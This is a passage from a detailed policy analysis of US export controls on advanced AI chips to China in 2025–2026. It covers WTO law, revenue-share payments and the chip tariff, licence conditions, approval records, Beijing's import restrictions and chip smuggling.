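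By that standard the American requirement would almost certainly breach Article XI, because officials can refuse licenses at their discretion and the exporters in the CSIS survey that rely on the Chinese market typically waited much longer than three months. China also complained of discrimination, since the United States treats exports to China more strictly than exports to most other members.

The United States therefore has to rely on Article XXI, the security exception. This allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and a war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States argues that each member decides for itself whether the exception applies, and that a panel therefore has nothing to review.

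WTO panels have disagreed since 2019, when one considered Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine. That panel held that a panel can decide for itself whether an emergency exists. If one does, the member has wide freedom to choose its response, but it must act in good faith, and the measure must be plausibly connected to its security. A member cannot relabel its trade interests as security interests. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine were plainly an emergency.

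The United States lost two such cases in December 2022, one over its steel and aluminium tariffs and the other over the labelling of goods from Hong Kong. In both, the panels found that international tensions were not grave enough to count as an emergency. China filed DS615 three days after the steel ruling.

A panel that followed those rulings might well decide that rivalry between two large trading partners is not an emergency either. The United States would have a better chance with the wording on military supplies, particularly the word "indirectly". The procurement records would support that argument, although China could answer that most of the chips go to civilian companies for commercial use. The 2026 policy would help China's case somewhat, because a restriction is harder to call essential when the government will lift it for approved buyers and take a share of the revenue. But Trump's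 economic reasons were for relaxing the controls, and a member needs no exception to allow more trade.

The WTO may never answer these questions. China could have requested a panel after 60 days of consultations but had not done so by the end of 2025. Even if China won, the United States could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because Washington blocked new appointments. The United States has already used such appeals to keep the steel and Hong Kong rulings from taking effect. China may also have mixed feelings about a strict ruling, since it uses licences to restrict its own rare-earth exports.

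## Licences granted with conditions and a payment

In August 2025 the US government began granting licences for AI chips in return for a share of the revenue. Officials had long attached conditions to licences, such as limits on who may use the goods, but charging an exporter a percentage of its sales was new. Over the next five months the government extended the approach from Nvidia's weakened H20 to the much stronger H200 and replaced the negotiated payment with a tariff.

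### The 15% agreement

Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD agreed to pay the same share of its MI308 revenue there. President Trump told reporters on 11 August that he had asked Jensen Huang for 20% and that Huang had negotiated the figure down. Trump also called the H20 obsolete, which made the payment hard to defend on security grounds. A chip too old to be dangerous would hardly need a licence, and the payment would not reduce any danger the chip did pose.

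The legal form of the agreement was unclear. Nvidia told investors at the end of August that officials expected 15% or more of its revenue from licensed H20 sales, but that the government had published no regulation requiring this. The company warned that such a payment might expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay. Nvidia's licensed H20 sales eventually came to only about $60 million, and a 15% share would have given the government about $9 million.

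### A tariff on chips that pass through the United States

When Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, he wrote that 25% would be paid to the United States, as Roll Call reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not mention a payment in the rule it issued the following month. The government instead collects the money through a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, which Trump imposed on 14 January 2026 under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. That section allows a president to restrict imports that threaten national security.

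Chips made in Taiwan and sold to China can incur a US import duty because they have to pass through the United States first. BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. It kept the presumption of denial for re-exports, which include shipments to China from any other country, and for transfers between companies inside China. It also requires a laboratory in the United States to test the chips. As ArentFox Schiff explains, an exporter therefore has to import foreign-made chips and pay the 25% duty before it can send them to China under a licence.

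Trump's proclamation taxes chips in two narrow performance bands. The first covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200. The second covers a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, which includes AMD's MI325X. Chips imported for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses are exempt. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules this out. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips bound for re-export.

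A 25% duty may amount to less than 25% of the seller's revenue, because customs officers apply the rate to the declared value of the goods when they arrive, which may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays. If Nvidia paid the duty on the full price of the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products it sold to China in the quarter to October 2026, the US government received about $600 million.

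Either payment makes it riskier to produce chips before getting a licence. The table uses the earlier invented example of a chip that costs $4,000 to make and sells for $10,000, on the assumption that the payment is a share of the full price.

| Payment | What the seller keeps | Chance of approval needed | Price that would leave the seller $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | 40% | $10,000 |
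| 15% | $8,500 | 47% | $11,765 |
| 25% | $7,500 | 53% | $13,333 |

A seller with no strong competitor could pass most of the payment on to its customers. As Chinese chips improve, the seller would have to absorb more of the payment or lose the sale.

### Are the payments legal?

The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied this strictly, ruling in *United States v. IBM* (1996) that the government could not tax insurance premiums on exported goods, even though the tax did not single out exports. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it rejected a harbour charge of 0.125% of the value of exported cargo. The government may charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to match their use of it. The Court found that the value of a cargo was a poor measure of how much its owner used the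 port.

A payment of 15% of revenue would almost certainly fail that test, because BIS does no more work on an application when the chips are expensive. The government could argue that Nvidia and AMD paid voluntarily, but they needed licences that only the government could grant. It would have a better defence if Nvidia shipped H20s from Taiwan to China without bringing them into the United States. Nvidia then arguably never exported them "from any State", and the constitutional ban may not apply.

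That defence does not work against the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which prohibits any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The government could reply that it was charging for sales after approval, not for considering the application. But officials issued the first H20 licences only after the companies had agreed to pay, and Trump described the percentage as his price for approving the sales. ECRA therefore seems the stronger ground for challenging the 15% agreement.

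The tariff has a firmer legal basis. The Constitution allows Congress to tax imports, and Congress has given the president broad powers under section 232. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld a president's use of that section to charge fees on imported oil. An importer owes the duty to the customs service whether or not BIS later grants an export licence, so the duty is harder to describe as a licence fee.

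A challenger could still argue that the tariff is a disguised export tax. The H200s leave from an American state, so the geographical defence no longer applies, and the exemptions for domestic use mean the duty falls largely on exports. The claim that importing these chips threatens national security is also odd, since they enter the country only for testing on their way to China. A court would probably uphold the tariff if it looked mainly at its form, but might not if it looked at its effect.

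Someone would have to bring the case, however. The companies that pay have the clearest right to sue, but they depend on the government for future licences. A claim under ECRA would also have to overcome the act's exemption from ordinary judicial review.

### The conditions of January 2026

Under the January rule, the exporter has to support its application with certifications or commit to providing them before export. Otherwise, the presumption of denial still applies.

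| Subject | Requirement | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to China | No more than 50% of the computing power shipped to American customers in the same product | The exporter |
| American supply | No delay to American orders and no diversion of factory capacity | The exporter |
| Barred users | No military or weapons use, and no one on the Entity List | The exporter |
| Customer screening | Procedures to stop barred users from gaining remote access | The buyer, through the exporter |
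| Remote users | A list of intended cloud customers in or from China and seven other places | The buyer, through the exporter |
| Physical security | A description of the arrangements for protecting the chips | The exporter |
| Testing | A check of every shipment by an independent American laboratory | The laboratory |

BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts of these certifications by any method it considers appropriate. But the laboratory is the only independent source of evidence the exporter must use.

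#### The cap and American supply

The Bureau of Industry and Security explains the 50% cap in units, but the regulation defines it in total processing performance (TPP). For a single chip model, the two measures give the same result. The exporter counts American sales from the product's launch to the date of the application, so the allowance grows as it sells more chips at home. If American customers have bought a million of one chip, the exporter can ship up to half a million to China.

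The cap also discourages companies from designing chips specially for China. BIS's summary includes a cut-off date that would exclude chips released after the rule, but the regulation omits it. Even without that date, a chip made only for China would have a cap of zero, because the cap is half of a chip's American sales. Nvidia could not repeat the H20 under this rule unless it also found American customers for the weaker chip.

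The supply condition could be stricter than the cap. An exporter must certify that filling Chinese orders will not delay any existing or new American order for its advanced chips, even if the American customer wants a different model. It must also certify that the exports will not use factory capacity that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for users in the United States. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so new H200 production could easily compete with Blackwell for capacity. Nvidia could meet this condition much more easily with H200s it already had in stock.

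This condition gives American AI companies priority for scarce chips. It may serve national security by preserving the American lead in computing power, but it does nothing to keep the exported chips away from the Chinese military.

#### Buyers and remote users

The rule bars military users and anyone on the Entity List from taking part in the sale or using the chips over a network. It does not bar companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. A company on that list, such as Tencent, can therefore qualify if officials accept that it will not use the chips for military purposes.

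The most demanding conditions concern cloud computing, in which a company rents out its chips over the internet. The exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users that are located, or have a parent company, in China, Russia, Iran or several other places. It must also verify that a buyer offering cloud services will not transfer the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees.

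Read literally, this condition would stop some buyers from publishing their models. Alibaba rents out computing power and also lets anyone download many of its models, which would mean transferring the weights to people it could not name in advance. It could use the H200s only to run models and train on other chips, but an American exporter would find this very hard to check. The rule allows the exporter to verify compliance through the buyer, which may mean relying on the buyer's assurance.

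#### The laboratory test

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a representative sample from each batch. BIS said in its press release that the testing was meant to verify the product's "performance and security", according to Nextgov, but the rule concentrates on performance. The laboratory must confirm that the chip's TPP, memory and connection speed do not exceed the figures in the application.

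Laboratory testing would catch an exporter that shipped a stronger chip than its licence allowed, but there was little doubt about what the H200 could do, because Nvidia publishes its specifications and sells it around the world. The main uncertainty is who will use the chip, which testing cannot show. The testing requirement has a clearer fiscal effect, because it brings the chips into the United States, where the government can tax them.

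BIS expected the rule to produce about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply under case-by-case review than under a presumption of denial. This supports the argument that a presumption of denial prevents many sales by discouraging companies from applying. BIS also estimated that the changes would add 28.3 hours of paperwork a year across all exporters, or about 17 minutes for each extra application. That seems far too little time to document American supply, a Chinese company's security and its cloud customers.

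### What officials had approved by May 2026

The records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November 2026 are the first to show in detail how the new policy works in practice. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that BIS's summary, dated 11 May, lists requests to sell 3,444,160 chips and approvals for 879,868, or about 26%, across 21 applications. Nvidia received permission to sell 579,868 chips and AMD 300,000. The tables list the status as "Approved, not shipped", so they are not evidence that any chips were delivered.

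The table lists the main buyers named in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), including their subsidiaries.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | On the Pentagon's 2026 list, according to the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | – |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | Yes |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 | – |
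| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | – |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | Yes |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | Yes |
| Other buyers | 307,868 | – | – |

The figure of 75,000 appears seven times, which strongly suggests that officials capped how much each buyer could get from each supplier. Tencent and ByteDance could double their allowance by buying from both Nvidia and AMD.

#### Why 26% is hard to interpret

On 19 December 2025, before BIS had issued the new rule, Nvidia applied to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. By May it had permission to sell Tencent 75,000, about a sixth of what it had requested. The other 370,000 chips are part of the gap between requests and approvals, although officials may not have formally refused them.

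If BIS returned such an application without action and the exporter filed a smaller one, adding up both applications would also overstate demand. Suppose a company applies for 445,000 chips, BIS returns the application, and the company then applies for 75,000 and gets a licence. The two applications total 520,000 chips, which gives an approval rate of 14%, even though the buyer never wanted more than 445,000.

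Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, took the low approval rate as evidence that officials were not approving everything they received, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Officials did approve fewer chips than applicants requested. But if a ceiling of 75,000 chips accounts for much of that gap, the low rate reflects limits on order size and is weak evidence of how carefully officials examined the buyers.

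The 50% cap may also have reduced the total. To use all their approvals, Nvidia would need to have sold about 1.16 million H200s to American customers, assuming its approvals were all for that chip, and AMD 600,000 MI325Xs. Selling all 3.4 million chips in the applications would have required American sales of nearly 6.9 million.

#### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

The four buyers that the committee identified as on the Pentagon's list received permission to buy 272,000 chips, 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that this was "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks, according to AsiaOne. He described the chips as already shipped, but the records show only that officials had approved the purchases.

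The Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licences, as Inquisitr notes, citing Bloomberg Law. It had already listed Tencent in January 2025. If Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were all added later, the share approved for companies already on the list was 17%. This timing weakens the charge that officials ignored the Pentagon's designations but does not remove it, since Tencent was one of the two largest named buyers. BIS also kept approving sensitive buyers after May. In July, Shepardson and Freifeld reported that a unit of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, had recently received approval to buy advanced American AI chips.

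### Doubts about the screening

The committee also identified three companies on several Nvidia applications, Maginfra, New Matrix and Aivres, that would handle the chips before they reached their final users. It cited public reports about the risk that these companies might divert chips. Mast called Maginfra and New Matrix "fake companies", though he spoke conditionally about whether BIS had approved sales through them.

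*NYT* (Times of AI, 2026) reports that the New York Times found the Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix to assemble H200 servers, although the firm had an empty office in Beijing and ties to a blacklisted company. The empty office is a warning sign that a visit could have revealed, though it does not prove smuggling, and the firm may do its work elsewhere. The January rule requires screening procedures and physical security arrangements for the final recipient, but not for a company that only assembles the servers.

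The committee also found that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application. If they gave the same rating to a large internet company and a little-known server assembler, the rating cannot have helped officials decide which sales needed closer attention.

#### Reported pressure on BIS staff

On the day the committee released the records, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* suggested that political pressure had affected the reviews. It cited three people with knowledge of the matter, who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff in recent months to approve H200 sales more quickly. Two of them said he had told staff to approve some exports over the objections of other departments, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.

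Commenting on the licence records that week, the Commerce Department told Reuters that its approach followed the January rule, which imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that several government agencies take part in licensing decisions. Both statements could be accurate even if Kessler overrode objections, because officials can consult a department without accepting its advice. The chair of the Operating Committee can decide against the other departments, subject to appeal.

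The anonymous accounts do not establish whether the objecting departments had a chance to appeal. If they did and chose not to, Kessler may only have pushed for a decision that the procedure allowed. If BIS issued licences without giving them that chance, it bypassed the main check on the Commerce Department's power. The accounts also describe "recent months" before November, so they may have little bearing on the approvals that officials had granted by 11 May.

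Nvidia defended the process by pointing out that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. The length of the review is weak evidence that it was careful, because BIS had a serious backlog at the time.

### Protecting security or rationing access?

Whether these conditions protect American security depends on their aim. If the aim is to keep chips from the Chinese military, the conditions on barred users, customer screening and remote access are the useful ones, but they also rely most on information from the buyer. The cap, the supply condition and the apparent ceiling of 75,000 chips do little to prevent military use, since a military laboratory may need only a few dozen chips.

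Limits on quantity make more sense if the aim is to slow Chinese AI as a whole, because rationing is then itself a security measure. But the US government approved a large quantity. If the approved chips were all H200s and MI325Xs, their combined TPP would equal that of about 6.5 million H20s, or about 276,000 of Nvidia's B300s. A government that wanted only to minimise China's computing power would not have approved so much, but one that also wanted to keep Chinese customers might have.

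The payment is the hardest part to justify as a security measure. The rate is the same for a carmaker as for a company on the Pentagon's list, and the money does not fund inspections in China. A higher price may discourage some purchases, but officials could limit sales more reliably by lowering the cap. The payment also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales it describes as a security risk. Even $600 million a quarter is small in the federal budget, so the payment's main value to the administration may be political, because it can show American taxpayers a return.

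One security advantage of conditional licences over refusal is that they can give officials information. To buy chips legally, a Chinese company has to disclose where it will keep them and which cloud customers will use them, which a buyer of smuggled chips does not. But these disclosures are of little use unless officials check them, and Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing* describes a bureau that was losing the staff it needed to do so.

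## Why most of the approved chips did not reach China

An American licence allows Nvidia to send a chip to a Chinese customer, but the Chinese government can still stop the chip at the border or tell the customer not to buy it. Beijing did this with the H20 in 2025 and, more selectively, with the H200 in 2026.

### Beijing's response to the H20

On 31 July 2025, just over two weeks after Nvidia announced that the US government would allow H20 sales again, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. The regulator suggested that outsiders might be able to track the H20 or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such "backdoor".

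The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. The Chip Security Act, then a new bill, would have required exporters to build in a way to verify a chip's location. But the bill was a proposal for future chips, not evidence about the H20, and the regulator published no technical findings.

In August, according to press reports, officials advised Chinese companies against buying the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that by October customs officers at major ports were checking chip shipments to make sure companies had stopped ordering it.

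Nvidia had thought it might ship at least $2 billion of H20s in the quarter to late October 2025 but sold only about $50 million, according to VectorShift, which summarises earnings calls. Kress told investors that sizable orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). She did not say how much each had contributed. Some Chinese customers already had US licences, so US licensing was no longer the only obstacle.

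### A second permission

Beijing at first seemed more welcoming to the H200. In January 2026 China agreed to import several hundred thousand of the chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. But in late February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By mid-May the United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers, as well as distributors including Lenovo and Foxconn, but TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, found no reports of deliveries.

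Chinese buyers also needed their own government's permission. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had to approve each purchase. In July officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, according to The Information, cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is about a third of the 579,868 chips that American officials had allowed Nvidia to sell by May.

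Needing approval from both governments makes it much riskier to produce chips for China. In the earlier hypothetical example, a company that had to pay 25% to the US government needed at least a 53% chance of making the sale to justify producing the chips. If each government is 70% likely to approve the sale, and the two decisions are independent, the chance that both approve is only 49%, so the company would not make the chips.

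On 14 July Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that this covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. Kessler was describing shipments under licences for the H200 "and equivalents", so apparently few of AMD's licensed chips had been shipped either. His statement did not cover smuggled chips.

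The first large deliveries followed in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. By early November, several major internet companies had obtained about that number, AsiaOne reported. Tencent's 10,000 chips were 13% of the number BIS had approved it to buy from Nvidia.

### The chips held in Hong Kong

The Financial Times also reported that Beijing wanted each company to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland, and that regulators were directing buyers to Hong Kong. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) repeats the claim but seems to rely on the same report, so it adds little independent support. The Financial Times put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, but the records released by the House committee point to a ceiling of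 75,000. BIS may have raised the ceiling after May, or the newspaper's sources may have been imprecise.

Later reporting supports the main claim. In November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. But the August and November reports differ on what Beijing intended. The August report said officials wanted companies to use the chips in Hong Kong, while the November report said the chips were in storage until officials let them into the mainland.

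The instruction to use the chips in Hong Kong may have amounted to a refusal for most buyers. Tom's Hardware says that Hong Kong cannot power the chips. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, before counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the stockpiled chips needed a licence to go there. If Kessler was right that very few had arrived by mid-July, most of the 600,000 must have arrived in less than four months. If they also passed through the United States for testing and duty, as licensed chips must, they had already met the main American conditions for shipment but still lacked Beijing's approval.

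This reasoning depends on an estimate from two unnamed people. Their figure of 600,000 chips slightly exceeds the number of Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by May, and it excludes the chips that reached the mainland. BIS approved more buyers later, which could explain the excess, but the estimate could also be too high, or some of the chips could have reached Hong Kong without a licence.

### How many chips did $2.4 billion buy?

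The most reliable figure for 2026 comes from Nvidia, which sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. The company did not give the number of chips. If it had sold all 579,868 approved chips for that amount, the average price would have been about $4,100, far too low for an H200, so it must have sold only a fraction of them.

We can estimate the fraction by assuming that Nvidia received $30,000 per chip. Nvidia does not publish a price, but $30,000 is broadly in line with what Chinese buyers were quoted in late 2025, when an eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan, judging by the price history in AsiaOne. At 6.5 yuan to the dollar, that is roughly $38,000 per chip, including the rest of the server.

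| Assumed revenue per chip | Chips sold | Share of the 579,868 approved by May |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 120,000 | 21% |
| $30,000 | 80,000 | 14% |
| $40,000 | 60,000 | 10% |
| $67,000 | 36,000 | 6% |

The last row uses the price in a Chinese university's procurement notice of 21 October, which listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Nvidia probably received much less, because the price would include any reseller's margin.

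The estimate of 80,000 chips would be too high if the $2.4 billion included a lot of networking equipment or complete servers, and too low if it included many of the cheaper H20s. Some of the chips sold may also not have reached the mainland. If "several" means three to six, the companies with about 10,000 chips each had 30,000 to 60,000 in total, or 5% to 10% of the Nvidia chips approved by May. Reuters also heard of small quantities arriving through intermediaries and indirect routes.

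At $30,000 each, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter, so Nvidia cannot have recorded most of them as sold by 25 October. This fits the August report that it was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, and suggests that Nvidia bore much of the risk that Beijing would refuse them. Unlike the H20, the H200 is a full-strength chip that Nvidia could try to sell elsewhere.

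### The halt in November

Reuters reported that Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced the halt in licensed shipments on 17 November without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent. Nvidia's forecast of about $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter, which runs to the end of January 2027, assumed no sales of data-centre computing products to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The defence bill that Congress published in December would make it harder to resume shipments, because it includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, which was written to cancel existing licences.

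Beijing's import restrictions are one plausible reason for the halt, since Nvidia had little to gain from adding to the chips already in Hong Kong. Another is politics in Washington, where the Commerce Department had issued its new rule on overseas data centres the day before. The rule did not prohibit licensed H200 sales to China, but Nvidia may have taken it as a sign that the government was becoming less tolerant of business with China.

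A change of leadership at Nvidia may also have contributed. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200, resigned the week before Nvidia announced the halt. In April he had said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On the day of the halt, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. The committee's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

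This evidence is consistent with a board giving up about 2% of the company's revenue to reduce its political exposure. But it is circumstantial, and the halt cannot explain why so few chips had reached the mainland before it.

### China's motives

Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware. The reported July guidance fits this well. Officials were willing to allow some H200s for training, where Chinese chips had yet to match them, but wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). This gave domestic chipmakers a large market while limiting the harm to China's AI developers.

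A closely related motive is avoiding dependence on American chips. The United States had already cut off the H20 without notice, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick had openly hoped to make Chinese developers dependent on American technology. A government that feared another cut-off would restrict imports in much the same way as one that wanted to help Huawei, so the import rules alone do not show which motive mattered more.

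The alleged security flaws seem less important. If Chinese officials had believed that American chips could be shut down remotely, they would have had good reason to keep them out of government systems, and it would have been odd to let the country's largest internet companies install thousands of them.

Beijing may also have wanted to use chip imports as a bargaining tool. By approving purchases one at a time, it could admit more chips when relations with Washington improved and fewer when they worsened, without announcing a change of policy. The American decision to allow H200 sales had followed trade negotiations between the two countries. These facts show that Beijing could bargain with imports, but there is more direct evidence for the industrial motives.

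### Were the American terms to blame?

Chinese companies might also have turned down the H200 because of the conditions attached to it. The 25% duty raised its cost, and buyers that rented out computing power had to disclose their cloud customers to a foreign government. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) attributed the lack of deliveries in May to both Beijing's security concerns and export rules.

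Slow American licensing is most convincing as an explanation for the first months of 2026. BIS had only just changed its review policy and was still working through the applications, which probably caused part of the delay. If China did agree in January to admit several hundred thousand chips, it may not have been the main obstacle that winter.

The argument that the duty deterred buyers is much weaker for the summer and autumn, when Chinese buyers were paying far more than the licensed price. Assuming a price of $30,000 per chip, the duty would raise the cost to at most $37,500. The university's notice listed the H200 at about $67,000, and by the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip server, or about $115,000 per chip. Buyers facing those prices are unlikely to have refused licensed chips because of the duty. Some may have paid extra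 to avoid the disclosure rules, but the largest internet companies took licensed chips when Beijing let them.

Those companies also turned to weaker products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to an October Reuters report that AsiaOne cites. The card complies with the American export limits. The order suggests that the companies still wanted Nvidia's products, and they may have preferred chips without the H200's conditions.

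Beijing's import restrictions seem to be the main reason that most of the approved H200s had not reached the mainland by November, though American licensing accounts for some of the delay before the summer. An American de facto ban therefore does not explain all the missing sales. But the United States probably contributed indirectly, because the sudden H20 halt had given Beijing a strong reason to limit its companies' reliance on American chips.

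## Smuggling, overseas data centres and the widening of the licence requirement

Chinese companies have also used American AI chips that no one had a licence to export to them. Smugglers have taken chips into China through third countries, some Chinese companies have bought them through foreign subsidiaries, and others have rented computing power from data centres outside China. Only smuggling was illegal from the start. A Chinese company could legally buy chips through a subsidiary in Singapore until November 2023, and it could generally rent them for commercial purposes from another company's data centre there until November 2026.

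A licence requirement aimed at one country raises the price of chips there, which makes smuggling profitable. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking several times what Nvidia probably charged for an H200. Better enforcement makes chips scarcer, which increases the profit for smugglers who still get through. If buyers rent chips in overseas data centres instead, only data has to cross the border.

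BIS has responded to each of these problems by requiring more licences:

| Problem | Response | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments through third countries | Licences for 43 more countries (2023) and another five (2026) | In force |
| Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies | Licences based on the buyer's headquarters (2023) | In force |
| Diversion from anywhere in the world | Worldwide framework (January 2025) | Never enforced, now rescinded |
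| Unlisted affiliates of companies on the Entity List | Affiliates rule (September 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Remote access | Licences for overseas data centres (November 2026) | In force, with extra time for existing services |

### How many chips get through

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. This supports the claim that smuggling was substantial, but the range is too wide to help much in judging whether it was growing.

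The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months. At $30,000 each, that would be 33,000 chips, or roughly 130,000 a year, close to the median estimate. The number may have been smaller because black-market buyers probably paid more than $30,000 per chip, though the newspaper could count only the sales it had traced.

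Court cases provide firmer evidence, but about much smaller quantities. On 8 December 2025 federal prosecutors in Texas unsealed a case in which a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty. The company and its owner had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or 4% of the median estimate for 2024. On the same day, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200.

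In 2026 prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. One was an executive and another a senior employee, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Prosecutors allege that the scheme included deceiving inspectors. If so, even physical inspections may not establish where chips are.

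The law makes it difficult to hold the original seller responsible. Nvidia sells many chips through server makers, distributors and resellers. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia is not liable for a reseller's actions unless Nvidia has "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. A company may not deliberately avoid learning the facts, and it must ask questions when there are warning signs. Foreign resellers are also liable, but the United States may need another government to extradite them before it can try them.

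### Headquarters and the worldwide framework

The headquarters rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted in October 2023 covers purchases by a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries, but not chips that a Singaporean company buys and later resells.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last week of the Biden administration, would have extended the licence requirement to the whole world. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips with few restrictions. Most other countries could each have imported up to 790 million TPP of computing power through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A data-centre company could have applied for approved status in a particular country. According to BIS's answers to exporters, the company would then have had its own allocation, which would not have counted against the country's.

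Speakers on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* said the framework had two aims, to keep the largest AI systems in the United States and to stop chips being diverted to China. Worldwide limits help prevent diversion because they leave smugglers no large, unmonitored market to buy in. But they also restrict countries with no record of diversion. Poland and Portugal, both members of NATO and the European Union, were outside the group of eighteen.

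The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, complained that the government had not formally consulted it and called the framework "poorly calibrated" (SIA (2025)). It also rejected the government's claim that most AI technology would be unaffected. Its members would have lost sales, but its complaint about consultation did not depend on any forecast of those losses.

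Companies were due to comply with most of the framework from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework.

This created a new problem, because the framework had moved the headquarters requirement to a different section of the regulations. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), exporters asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement too. BIS confirmed only on 31 May 2026, more than a year later, that exporters still needed licences for these sales (BIS, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) notes that the requirement had remained in force throughout. The BIS guidance also reassured "bona fide" data-centre operators that they could keep using chips they already had, but it did not define "bona fide".

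### The affiliates rule

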